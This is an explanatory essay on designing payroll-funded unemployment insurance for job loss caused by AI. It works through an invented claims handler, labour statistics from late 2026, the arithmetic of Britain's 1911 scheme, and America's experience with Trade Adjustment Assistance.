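# Payroll-Funded Unemployment Insurance for AI-Driven Job Loss: Designing the Scheme and Testing Whether Its Contributions Survive Automation

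## What unemployment insurance is, and the job loss it would have to cover

Unemployment insurance pays a time-limited benefit to people who lose a job, as a right earned through past contributions. The law requires employers, workers or both to pay these contributions, which are levied on employment or pay and reserved for the scheme. Britain set up the first compulsory national scheme in 1911, and many countries now run one.

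NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, a short piece from an American workers' rights group, gives four aims for such a scheme: steady people's incomes, give them time to find a good new job, keep them attached to the workforce, and support spending in a downturn. These aims can conflict, since a benefit that lets someone hold out for a good job may also keep that person out of work for longer.

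AI poses a particular problem for a scheme funded by payroll contributions, because when software replaces a worker, the fund gains a claimant and loses the contributions on that worker's wage. The scheme can handle this if the worker soon finds another job, as in ordinary unemployment. Otherwise, the fund pays benefits for longer while continuing to miss those contributions.

### One worker's claim

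Ines, an invented worker, handles claims at an insurance company and earns 800 a week, in whatever currency. The scheme takes 2% of pay, so the fund receives 16 a week from her job, or 4,992 over six years. It spends the money on people who are out of work at the time and holds anything left over as a reserve, rather than keeping an account in her name.

Then the company installs software that settles routine claims, and dismisses her. She gets nothing for the first week because the scheme has a waiting period, the first days or weeks of unemployment for which it pays no benefit. From the second week she gets 400, half her old pay, so her replacement rate (benefit as a share of previous pay) is 50%. To keep the benefit she has to meet job-search conditions, which means being available for work, looking for it, and accepting a suitable offer.

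If she starts a new job after ten weeks, she has drawn 3,600, less than the contributions paid on her old job, and contributions on her pay begin again. If she finds nothing, she exhausts her right to benefit after 26 weeks of payments, having drawn 10,400. Contributions on her wage would take twelve and a half years to cover that sum. The scheme can afford it only because most people who pay in are not claiming, and at these rates it needs 25 people in work for every person who draws.

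So the fund can cover the job losses if claims handling disappears as an occupation, provided that other occupations survive and hire most of the former claims handlers. At 2%, it can't cover losses like these across a large part of the economy at once.

### Other kinds of support

Several other payments go to people in Ines's position, and proposals about AI often run them together.

| | Who pays | Who qualifies | What loss it makes good |
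|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employers, workers or both, through contributions | People who lose a job and have contributed for long enough | Part of their former pay, for a limited time |
| Unemployment assistance | Taxpayers in general | People without work, usually only if their income and savings are low | A lack of means, whatever they earned before |
| Severance pay | The employer who dismisses the worker | Dismissed workers, often after a minimum length of service | The loss of the job itself, usually with a lump sum |
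| Wage insurance | Contributors or taxpayers, depending on the scheme | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Part of the gap between old pay and new |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers in general, in most proposals | Everyone | No particular loss |

Severance pay would reach Ines even if she started a new job the next morning, but she might get none if her employer went bankrupt. Unemployment assistance could support her once her insurance benefit ran out, though her savings or a partner's earnings might disqualify her. Wage insurance would pay her nothing while she was out of work. If she then took a job at 500 a week, wage insurance that covered half her loss in pay would add 150 a week, whereas unemployment insurance stops as soon as she is back in work, however low her new pay. Wage insurance could therefore matter a good deal with AI, because a displaced worker may find a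 new job quickly and still have lost most of what her old skills were worth.

A basic income can be paid without determining who has lost what, but it is expensive. In a country where 4 in every 100 adults draw unemployment benefit, paying the same sum to every adult costs 25 times as much, before any savings on other programmes.

In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would call for policies other than unemployment insurance. That seems right for anyone who exhausts the benefit with no job in prospect. The scheme supports people between jobs, and its time limit is based on the assumption that they will find another.

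### What the scheme charges, and how automation can hurt it

The contribution base is what the scheme charges contributions on. It can be the number of insured workers, with a flat sum due for each, or the part of their pay that is subject to contributions. Many schemes set a contribution ceiling and charge nothing on pay above it. If the ceiling in Ines's country is 1,000 a week, the scheme collects 20 a week for a director earning 3,000, only 4 more than it collects for Ines.

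The contribution base depends on the wage bill, which is the total pay in the economy. The wage bill equals national income multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of that income paid to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders, landlords and lenders.

Suppose national income is 1,000 and the labour share is 60%, so the wage bill is 600. If AI raises national income to 1,200 but the labour share drops to 45%, the wage bill falls to 540. National income has grown by a fifth, but the scheme has a tenth less pay on which to charge contributions. If the labour share had dropped only to 55%, the wage bill would have grown to 660. A falling labour share therefore shrinks the wage bill only if it falls faster than income grows. The contribution base may also move differently from the wage bill, because the base excludes pay above the ceiling and the earnings of people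 outside the scheme.

Automation can hurt a fund in two ways: more people draw benefit, and there is less pay to collect contributions from. In the short run, the extra claims cause nearly all of the damage. If 104 workers are on Ines's terms, with 100 in work and 4 drawing benefit, the fund collects 1,600 a week and pays out 1,600. If AI then puts another 4 out of work, weekly income falls by 4% to 1,536, while spending doubles to 3,200.

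If those 4 people never find work, their benefit ends after 26 weeks and spending falls back to 1,600. The accounts nearly balance again, but the 4 people are still out of work and no longer receive benefits. A solvent fund is therefore poor evidence that a scheme is protecting anyone.

The contribution base can also shrink without anyone claiming benefit. If an employer stops recruiting graduates, it dismisses nobody, but the scheme loses the contributions on the wages they would have earned. Most of those graduates can't draw benefit because they have no contribution record. Smaller pay rises have a similar effect, as do moves from insured jobs into self-employment that the scheme doesn't cover. These losses build up slowly and, unlike a burst of claims, have no fixed end date.

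### AI and employment in late 2026

American unemployment is low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the rate in November was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% and 7.8 million a year earlier. The rate also fell from 2.9% to 2.4% among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, who do much of the office work that AI can now take on.

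New claims for benefit, the figure closest to a fund's own costs, are lower still by historical standards. They fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969, though an economist at the investment bank Jefferies warned that seasonal adjustment around Thanksgiving may have affected the number (EconoTimes, *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969*, 2026). The four-week average, which smooths out some of that, was 194,000. It has mostly been between 200,000 and 240,000 since 2022 (Brown, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, 2026).

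The fall in the unemployment rate makes the labour market look stronger than it is, though. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force, meaning everyone in work or looking for it, shrank by about a million over the year. The Bureau's table shows that the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 in twelve months, but the number of people in work also fell, by 123,000. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job in November but did not count as unemployed, because they had not looked in the previous four weeks or could not have started. Of the unemployed, 1.9 million had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, which is about when Ines's benefit runs out.

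Economists disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks that the economy is at or near full employment and that firms are short of people to hire. Wage growth doesn't fit this view well. Employers competing for scarce workers usually have to raise pay faster than prices, but hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. For a fund financed by a charge on pay, slow wage growth is a small warning sign, even with claims this low.

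Britain has a similar mix. Unemployment fell to 4.6% in July to September, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), although the Office for National Statistics cautioned that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) also reports that payroll employment fell by 34,000 and that vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic. Few vacancies and few dismissals can persist together for a long time, which mostly hurts people trying to get into work.

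The most quoted count of AI job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find work and tallies the layoffs US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced cuts in November and 692,510 for the year through November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, as Human Resources Director (2026) reports in *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*. They have cited AI for 142,393 cuts so far in 2026, up 160% on a year earlier, and for 214,218 since 2023.

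Job cuts attributed to AI are growing fast but are still few. Employers' AI-attributed cuts over eleven months total fewer people than filed new benefit claims in that one very quiet week in November. The monthly figures also vary widely, and October's was 1,265. A few large announcements can account for most of a month's total, and some concern cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts are partly forecasts, and some never happen.

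It also reflects only the reasons employers give, which Challenger counts but does not verify, according to Human Resources Director. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, and another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, so the count could be too high or too low.

Research on exposed occupations, meaning those whose tasks AI can do, avoids the problem of stated reasons by using payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language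 Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use in eleven exposed Danish occupations to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

These results can both be true, because an average over all workers in an occupation can stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners. Both studies describe a period before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence about who is affected first than about how many people will be. If the American pattern holds, the early harm falls on people with short contribution records or none, whom a contributory scheme covers worst.

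Even good payroll data can't settle what caused job losses, because several things have been holding back hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation. Immigration also affects the unemployment rate. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says that with net immigration near zero, recent growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. If the workforce had been growing faster, the rate would have risen with the same hiring. Financial firms, including insurers, employ 129,000 fewer people than in May 2025, according to the Bureau. AI may explain some of that decline, but nobody can yet say how much.

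Forecasts of job loss are far higher than any of these measurements. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The November figures are nowhere near that, but his forecast extends to 2030. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, treats the pace and size of the losses as uncertain and argues for acting anyway.

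The pandemic offers some support for that argument. According to NELP, Congress had to create three new benefit programmes while record numbers of claims were coming in, and agencies with old computers and too few staff had to run them. Organised criminals had worked out how to steal the money by the time it was being paid out.

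## The British scheme of 1911, as a worked design

Britain chose to start its unemployment insurance while trade was good. Sydney Buxton, who headed the ministry in charge, the Board of Trade, told the Commons in May 1911 that this would let the fund build up a substantial reserve, according to the New Zealand Herald's *National Insurance* (1911). Contributions began in July 1912, and the fund paid no benefit for the first six months. By the end of that period it held £1,115,000, according to Cohen's *Insurance Against Unemployment with Special Reference to British and American Conditions* (1921).

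The rules are in Part II of the *National Insurance Act 1911* (Part I set up health insurance). The sums are simple enough to check by hand and are in pre-decimal currency, with 12 pence (d) to the shilling (s) and 20 shillings to the pound.

| Decision | Rule in 1911 |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Manual workers aged 16 or over in building, construction of works, shipbuilding, mechanical engineering, ironfounding, vehicle construction and the sawmilling that goes with them |
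| Who pays | 2½d a week from the worker, 2½d from the employer, and a third of their total from the state |
| Amount of benefit | 7s a week, whatever the worker earned before |
| Waiting period | One week |
| Longest duration | 15 weeks in any 12 months |
| Link to contributions | One week of benefit for every five contributions |
| Entry test | Work in an insured trade in at least 26 separate weeks of the past five years |
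| Misconduct, or leaving without just cause | No benefit for six weeks |
| Strike or lock-out at the workplace | No benefit while the stoppage lasts |

A hypothetical shipyard labourer earns 25s a week. (Cohen cites an estimate that half the men in the insured trades earned less.) He has paid 40 contributions when the yard lays him off, and he is out of work for twelve weeks. He gets nothing in the first week, 7s a week for the next eight, and nothing for the last three, because 40 contributions entitle him to only eight weeks of benefit. He has lost £15 in wages and received £2 16s. Benefit replaces 28% of his wages in the weeks he draws it and 19% over the whole spell. He would have needed 75 contributions, or nearly a year and a half of steady work, to qualify for the full 15 weeks.

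Seven shillings was low even for the time. According to Cohen, trade unions and public schemes usually paid about half of normal wages. Cohen thought a uniform benefit had to be lower, because everyone received the same amount and it had to be small enough not to tempt the worst-paid labourer to stay idle. For a fitter earning 40s, the benefit replaced 17.5% of wages.

The waiting week was less harsh than it looks for people who were often in and out of work. Two spells of unemployment of at least a week each counted as one if no more than six weeks separated them, so the worker drew benefit from the first day of the second spell.

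### Proving a claim

A claimant had to be capable of work but unable to find suitable employment. He signed a register every working day at the labour exchange, the state's job-placement office, which could offer him any vacancy it had. Cohen regards this as the core of the scheme, because the office that paid his benefit could also check whether suitable work was available. Parliament later added a requirement that claimants prove they were looking for work.

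An insured worker kept his benefit if he refused a job left vacant by a strike or lock-out, or a job in his own district that paid less than he usually earned there. He could also refuse a job in another district if it paid less than the rate agreed there between unions and employers, or the rate that good employers there paid. He could therefore hold out for his trade's normal wage, which works well as long as employers still offer jobs at that wage.

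The words "capable of work" also separated unemployment insurance from the health scheme, which paid only people who were incapable of work. In his introduction to Clarke's *The National Insurance Act 1911* (1912), the Solicitor-General, Sir John Simon, argued that the two schemes had to start together. Healthy men without work would have a reason to call themselves ill if sickness insurance came first, and sick men would have a reason to call themselves well if unemployment insurance did.

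An insurance officer decided each claim. A worker who disagreed could go to a court of referees, with equal numbers of employers and workers and a neutral chairman, and an umpire settled any remaining dispute between the court and the officer. Up to the end of May 1913, the scheme turned down 37,424 of 420,802 claims, or 8.9%. In nearly half of these cases, the claimant could not show 26 weeks of insured work, which was hard to prove when the weeks predated insurance records. Parliament soon changed that test. Another 39% of the rejected claimants had left their jobs without just cause or lost them through misconduct. Only 74 claims failed because the worker had used up his benefit.

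### Why the scheme began with unstable trades

Winston Churchill, Buxton's predecessor at the Board of Trade, explained the choice of trades to the Commons in a speech that Cohen quotes. Unemployment in these trades was high even in the best years, and it rose and fell with the seasons and the trade cycle. Employers in these trades also responded to a slump by dismissing people, whereas coal mines and textile mills usually cut everyone's hours or days, so workers there shared the loss without insurance.

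A private insurer would have avoided building and shipbuilding. A voluntary public scheme might also have struggled, since the men most likely to lose their jobs had the most reason to join. Britain made membership compulsory, which kept the steadier workers in. According to Cohen, a scheme that only subsidised existing voluntary insurance would have left about seven-eighths of the workers in these trades unprotected.

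The shared cost also made compulsion easier for steady workers to accept. Each worker paid 2½d a week, three-eighths of the total 6⅔d paid in for him. If the fund balanced and employers bore their own share, anyone with more than three-eighths of the average risk could expect to get back more than he paid.

These trades suited time-limited insurance because the work usually came back. The average payment per claim in the early months was 8s 6d, little more than one week's benefit. In one week of June 1913, less than six months after payments began, nearly 30% of those claiming had claimed at least twice before. Trade was unusually good at the time, which makes the scheme look better in these figures, but the claimants were moving between jobs in trades that still had work for them. Fifteen weeks of benefit was ample for most of them, but it might be far too short for Ines, the claims handler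 whose occupation is disappearing.

Insuring only some trades caused constant trouble over borderline cases. The Act classified workers by the work they did, whatever their employer's business. A French polisher was therefore insured while he polished a window frame, which was building work, but not while he polished a wardrobe. A man laying a new drain was insured, but his colleague relaying the old drain at the other end was not. W. A. Bailward of the Charity Organisation Society, whom Cohen quotes on these cases, concluded that a compulsory scheme would eventually have to cover every trade. In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme to about twelve million people, leaving out farm workers and domestic servants.

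### What the actuary assumed

The actuary Thomas Ackland costed the plan in *Report on the Scheme for Insurance Against Unemployment* (1911). He wrote, as quoted by Cohen, that no data existed from which to calculate the rate of unemployment "on what might be considered an actuarial basis". Buxton was less careful when he assured the Commons that the proposals rested on good actuarial calculations.

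The best records came from trade unions that already paid their members when they were out of work, but these records covered only some crafts. Ackland took the rate for carpenters and plumbers and doubled it to get a rate for building as a whole. He could see that unemployment differed a good deal from trade to trade, but he could not measure the differences well enough to vary contributions or benefits by age, occupation or wage. The government had considered paying 6s a week in building and 7s in the other trades, but gave up the idea for lack of statistics.

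A 1928 newspaper article, *Unemployment Insurance*, reports that Ackland assumed 8% of the insured overall would be out of work. The article is weak evidence for such an important number, but the number closely fits the scheme's arithmetic.

### Working the balance

For each week of work, the fund received 2½d from the worker, 2½d from the employer and 1⅔d from the state, or 6⅔d in all. A week of benefit cost 84d, so the fund needed 12.6 weeks of contributions to pay for it.

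The same calculation gives the balancing point, the level of unemployment at which a fund's income equals its spending. If *c* is the weekly income from each contributor and *b* is the weekly benefit, the fund can afford *c/b* recipients per contributor, which here is 0.079. The fund therefore balances when recipients make up *c/(b + c)*, or 7.4%, of all insured workers (contributors and recipients together).

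The Act allowed the Treasury to take up to a tenth of the fund's receipts to run the scheme. Taking the full tenth would leave 6d a week from each contributor and lower the balancing point to 6.7%.

Both figures are below the 8% that Ackland reportedly assumed, but the scheme could still balance at 8% because not everyone out of work draws benefit. Suppose that 8 of every 100 insured workers have no job. The other 92 bring in 552d a week after administration costs, enough to pay benefit to 6.6 people. The fund balances if the remaining 1.4, or 18% of those out of work, receive nothing because they are in their waiting week, have used up their benefit or are disqualified. If spells of unemployment lasted five and a half weeks on average, the waiting week alone would account for that 18%. The waiting week therefore saved the fund a good deal of money, as well as discouraging trivial claims,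 and a designer who shortens it has to find that money elsewhere.

The scheme allowed one week's benefit for every five contributions, but unlike a savings account, it promised much more in total than the fund could pay. Five contributions brought in only 33d and entitled a worker to 84d. If all the insured had drawn their full entitlement, the fund would have paid out two and a half times its income. That income could cover only about 40% of the maximum entitlement, or 36% after administration costs.

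Ines's scheme needs 25 people in work for every claimant, about twice as many as the British one. Each worker's weekly contribution covers 4% of a week's benefit in her scheme, but covered nearly 8% in the 1911 scheme because the benefit was so low. A low replacement rate makes a fund more robust without raising contributions, but claimants receive less.

The early fund came nowhere near its limit. Cohen's accounts for 1914 show £1,802,940 in contributions from workers and employers and £530,593 in benefit, or roughly one week of benefit for every 57 weeks of contributions. The balance passed £18 million in 1919, after very high wartime demand for labour, though the fund later fell into debt. Buxton had planned for the surplus, and it is little evidence of whether 8% was a sound assumption over a full cycle of good and bad years.

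### A flat charge on each job

The contribution was a fixed sum per head. A labourer on 20s a week paid 2½d, about 1% of his wage, and a craftsman on 40s paid the same 2½d, about 0.5%. The contribution base was therefore the number of insured jobs, not the wage bill. Since the benefit was also flat, the formula for the balancing point does not include wages.

The 1911 scheme's flat contribution per worker matters for automation because employment and pay can move differently. If a scheme covers 100 workers and they all keep their jobs but take a 10% pay cut, contributions set as a percentage of pay fall by 10%, while flat contributions stay the same. If instead 10 workers lose their jobs and the other 90 get pay rises that keep the total wage bill unchanged, percentage contributions stay the same, while flat contributions fall by 10%. A flat charge therefore protects a fund against falling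 wages but exposes it fully to falling employment, which makes it a worse choice than a percentage charge if AI replaces many clerks and raises the pay of the remaining professionals.

A flat contribution also weighs most heavily on low-paid work. In April 1911 the Labour MP J. R. Clynes asked whether low-paid labourers would pay less than other workmen, and Buxton declined to go into details (Hansard, 1911). Under the Act, all adults paid the same rate, and only workers under 18 paid less, at 1d.

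Parliament could have graded unemployment contributions by wage, as it did health contributions in Part I of the same Act. Under the health scheme, most men paid 4d a week and their employers 3d. A man aged 21 or over who earned no more than 1s 6d a day, without board and lodging, paid nothing, while his employer paid 6d and the state added 1d. A 1911 pamphlet, *National Insurance Against Sickness and Unemployment*, contrasts Britain's mainly flat rates with the system in Germany, where contributions and benefits both rose with wages.

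The flat rate kept the scheme simple because nobody had to record what anyone earned. The employer bought stamps at a post office, stuck them in the worker's unemployment book, and took the worker's half out of his wages. The law forbade deducting the employer's half too. A worker who lost his job took the book to the exchange, where it served as his contribution record.

For short engagements, each side paid 1d for a single day's work, 2d for two days, and the full 2½d for anything longer in the week. An employer who hired a different man on each of six days therefore paid 6d, against 2½d for keeping one man all week. The Board of Trade could remove this penalty for employers who hired through a labour exchange by letting them count several men's short engagements as one continuous job. The aim was to draw casual hiring into the exchanges, where officials could offer men steadier work. Gig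 work poses a similar problem today, although much of it falls outside employment contracts and so would have escaped the 1911 charge.

Fixed sums also lose value as prices rise. By 1921 Parliament had more than doubled the benefit, to 15s, but Cohen estimated that the new sum bought less than 7s had in 1914.

### Rebates and training

One of the Act's minor clauses addressed a question that is still debated, whether employers who keep people in work should pay less. It refunded a third of the employer's own contributions for any worker who stayed with the firm all year and had at least 45 contributions. This resembled the later practice of experience rating, which charges an employer more when its former workers draw more benefit. The 1911 rebate took no account of why a worker left, so an employer lost it whether the worker had been dismissed, found a better job or died.

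Employers did claim the refunds, and the fund paid out £113,107 in 1914, nearly 5% of its income from contributions and the state that year. But the refund came to at most 3s 7d a year for each worker, while a labourer on 25s a week cost £65 a year in wages. A refund that small is unlikely to have kept anyone in a job. Sir Hubert Llewellyn Smith, the Board of Trade's chief official, argued that the refunds were justified because steady employment saved the fund money. Cohen adds that the government had included them partly to win over employers.

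Another refund was meant to encourage firms to share out the work in a slump. If an employer put its workers on systematic short time and paid their contributions as well as its own, it could claim both back. The fund paid only £2,578 in these refunds in 1915 and £410 in 1916, when work was seldom slack. Cohen judged that the provision had not changed employers' behaviour much, and the 1920 Act left it out.

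The scheme promised a refund to workers who seldom claimed. At 60, a man with at least 500 weeks of contributions could take back whatever he had paid in beyond the benefit he had drawn, with compound interest at 2½%. A man who had made 500 contributions had paid in £5 4s 2d. If he had drawn ten weeks of benefit, or £3 10s, he would get back £1 14s 2d plus interest. This compensated men in steady work for sharing a fund with men who were often out of work. It also took money out of the pool, because an insurer normally uses the premiums of people who never claim to pay those who do.

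The Act also provided for retraining. If a man repeatedly failed to get or keep work and the insurance officer suspected a lack of skill, the officer could send him for a test at the fund's expense. The fund could also pay for instruction, but only if it seemed likely to remedy the problem and the officer thought it would reduce what the man cost the fund. Since no one could draw more than £5 5s in a year, this allowed for little more than a short course. If a man refused the test, or his lack of skill seemed beyond remedy, the officer might change his view of what counted as suitable work for him.

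Cohen, writing in 1921, regretted that the training clause had never come into use. He thought workers should get help to learn a new trade when an invention had ruined their old one. But the clause was meant for men who were bad at a trade that still existed, and an officer could hardly have applied it to a skilled man whose trade had disappeared.

### Borrowing and the emergency powers

In bad years the fund could draw on its reserve and then borrow from the Treasury, with no more than £3 million outstanding at any time. If the fund owed money and the Treasury judged it insolvent, the Board of Trade could temporarily raise contributions, cut benefit or shorten the period for which it was paid. The Act limited the increase to an extra penny a week each for workers and employers, always in equal amounts, and did not allow benefit to fall below 5s.

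| | Income per contributor | Weekly benefit | Contributors needed per recipient | Balancing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rates, before administration | 6⅔d | 84d | 12.6 | 7.4% |
| Normal rates, with a tenth for administration | 6d | 84d | 14.0 | 6.7% |
| Emergency limits, with a tenth for administration | 8.4d | 60d | 7.1 | 12.3% |

The powers to raise contributions and cut benefit were stronger than they look. The state paid a third of what the two sides paid, so an extra penny from each also raised the state's payment. Together with the cut in benefit, these increases nearly doubled the balancing point.

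The £3 million loan would last 40 weeks if the scheme covered 2.4 million people, close to the actual number, with its reserve gone and 15% of the insured drawing benefit. The fund would spend £126,000 a week and take in £51,000 after administrative costs. If the emergency powers were used to their limit, the weekly gap would shrink to £18,600 and the loan would last about three years. Both estimates assume that new claimants keep replacing those who reach the fifteen-week limit. The extra time would come from raising contributions for every job and cutting benefits for every claimant during a slump.

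Outside an emergency, the Board could revise contributions only after seven years, and then by no more than a penny each for employer and worker. It could also set different rates for different trades at that point, when the scheme would have produced the statistics that Ackland lacked. Seven years is a reasonable time to wait for evidence about a trade cycle, but it is far too long for a technology that can change an occupation in two or three years.

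## Deciding which job losses and which workers to insure

Under the 1911 Act, a shipyard labourer drew the same benefit whether he lost his job to a slump or a new machine. A designer today could keep that rule and cover every involuntary job loss, or cover only those caused by AI.

The narrower rule has some appeal. If AI makes a country richer at the expense of particular workers, it seems fair to compensate them, and they may need more help than most because their old occupation is shrinking. Paying only these workers also costs less. But somebody has to decide which losses count, and a worker who is wrongly refused has neither a wage nor a benefit.

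### Hard cases for a test of cause

Ines would pass any sensible test, because her company dismissed her after installing software that did her work. Suppose instead that her company used no AI, but a rival automated its claims department, cut its premiums and took so many customers that Ines's company had to dismiss her. AI would still have caused her job loss, but her employer would have no software to show an official. She would need to know the rival's costs and prove that customers left for the lower price rather than for another reason, such as slow service.

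If a company stops recruiting trainees, the people it would have hired don't know that they would have been hired. Neither rule helps them, because they never had the job.

Dismissals with mixed causes are probably the worst problem. Say Ines's department has 100 staff. New software lets 80 people do the work of 100, but the company also loses a tenth of its business, so it needs only 72 people and dismisses 28. If an official counts the software first, AI accounts for 20 of the dismissals and lost business for 8. If the official counts the lost business first, AI accounts for 18 and lost business for 10. Both counts are correct, but neither shows whether Ines lost her job because of AI.

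Employers' explanations are already a poor guide to whether AI caused a layoff, and a special benefit for AI layoffs would make them less reliable. Workers dismissed by a company that blamed AI to improve its image would have a reason to agree, since agreeing could qualify them for the benefit. Employers would deny that AI was the cause if the scheme charged them extra for AI layoffs, and they hold most of the evidence.

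Since March 2025, New York has required employers filing notices of large layoffs to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Yet in the Challenger count, employers across the country have blamed AI for well over 100,000 job cuts in 2026. The two counts cover different layoffs, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but it's hard to believe that AI and automation contributed to none of the layoffs in New York.

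A more basic objection to testing for cause is that workers who lose their jobs for different reasons can need the same help. A claims handler replaced by software and one dismissed when her employer went bankrupt are looking for the same disappearing jobs. A worker's chance of finding similar work is therefore a better basis for any extra support than the reason the last job ended.

### The American experience with proof of cause

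For decades, the United States tied some aid for displaced workers to the cause of their job loss. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to give retraining and longer income support to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The program's authority to admit new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

A claim for Trade Adjustment Assistance began with a petition to the Labor Department on behalf of a group of workers (Government Accountability Office, 2007). The group had to show that their jobs had moved abroad, or that they had lost them because directly competing imports had increased (Collins, 2012, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*). The second route resembles the case of workers who lose their jobs to an automated rival. But investigators could look up imports in customs records, whereas no official record shows which insurance claims a machine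 has handled.

Even with those records, the department took 107 days on average to process a petition in fiscal year 2002, according to GAO's 2004 report *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. Congress set a limit of 40 days, and the average fell to 38 the following year. Then a 2009 law led to a surge in petitions, and GAO later found that the average was 153 days, or nearly 22 weeks, in the quarter after the law took effect. With a wait that long, Ines would have used up most of her 26 weeks of ordinary benefit before learning whether she qualified for more.

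The department hired more staff, so the delay was partly due to poor preparation. But a wave of AI layoffs would produce a similar surge, and agencies seldom keep spare investigators in years with few claims.

Many workers who could have had help got little. For a 2006 report also titled *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, GAO surveyed workers from five plants that had closed because of trade. About three-quarters or more had received some help with finding work, but at most of the plants only a third or fewer had received training and long-term income support. The need to prove that trade caused the job losses can't explain all of this. Workers who never visited a help centre most often said they needed a job right away and had no time to go.

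The test of cause seems to have kept out many other workers. In 2007 GAO examined admitting a whole industry once the department had approved three petitions from it within 180 days. This might have doubled the number of eligible workers, which suggests that requiring proof firm by firm may have excluded about as many people as it let in. But some of the extra workers would have lost their jobs for other reasons, and GAO warned that the approach had its own design problems. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that TAA failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for.

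Several groups have nonetheless wanted to build on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The Federation of American Scientists proposed extending it to workers displaced by AI and robotics, and Manning (2025) called for research into an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could grow with need. The Century Foundation proposed making TAA universal, which would avoid the need to prove why a worker lost their job.

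A government could also use an economic statistic as the trigger, so that nobody would have to prove anything about AI. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill under which the federal government would respond automatically if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. But a national trigger suits a general slump much better than the loss of a few occupations. With unemployment at 4.0% in November, about 2.6 million more people would have to be out of work to reach the trigger, and claims handling could vanish as an occupation long before then.

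### Whether AI job loss is insurable

Insurance works best when an insurer can verify the loss, monitor behaviour that affects it, expect that losses will not all happen at once, and collect from many people who never claim. A scheme that covers every involuntary job loss meets the first condition fairly easily, because the employer stops paying wages and contributions. A separate scheme for job losses caused by AI fails it, because officials would also have to verify the cause.

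Checking behaviour is harder under either rule. Benefits can make people search less hard for work, and an official can't see how hard Ines is searching. The labour exchanges of 1911 could offer a man a vacancy and see whether he took it, but that check is much less useful when there are few vacancies in his occupation. AI insurance adds the risk that a company already planning to cut jobs will install some software first and attribute the cuts to automation.

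AI could do the most damage to the condition that losses don't all arrive together. A fund with 10,000 insured workers, each with a 4% chance of claiming in a year, should expect about 400 claims. If the workers' risks are independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results vary from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, so more than 440 claims would be rare.

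Now suppose that 2% of workers claim in nine years out of ten, and 22% in the tenth, when new software reaches every office at once. The average is still 4%, but the fund gets 200 claims in an ordinary year and 2,200 in the bad one. Insuring more workers with the same exposure doesn't reduce this swing. If job losses were independent, a fund with a million workers would get close to the average number of claims every year. When the same software threatens all of them, the bad year still brings five and a half times the average.

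A government can cover one year of widespread job losses by building a reserve beforehand and borrowing afterwards, as unemployment funds do in recessions, but it can't do this if every year becomes a bad year. American benefit claims in late 2026 show no such wave of losses, though claims data may not show one until the year it happens.

The scheme's coverage determines whether it has enough members who never claim. Suppose 100,000 claims handlers have their own fund, on the same terms as Ines's scheme, and 20,000 of them lose their jobs. The fund then has four contributors for each recipient, but it needs 25. In a national scheme with 10 million members, the same 20,000 people are 0.2% of the insured. Britain's 1911 scheme could begin with a few unstable trades because most of their unemployed soon went back to work, but a fund for occupations that AI is eliminating can't rely on that.

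Private insurers also face the problem that workers know things about their own jobs that an insurer doesn't. Nathaniel Hendren, in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), used an American survey that asks older workers how likely they are to lose their job in the coming year. Their answers helped predict who lost their job, even after Hendren controlled for characteristics an insurer could observe. People also cut their spending before losing a job, and their spouses became more likely to work. Hendren estimated that this private knowledge would stop an insurer from making a profit at any price.

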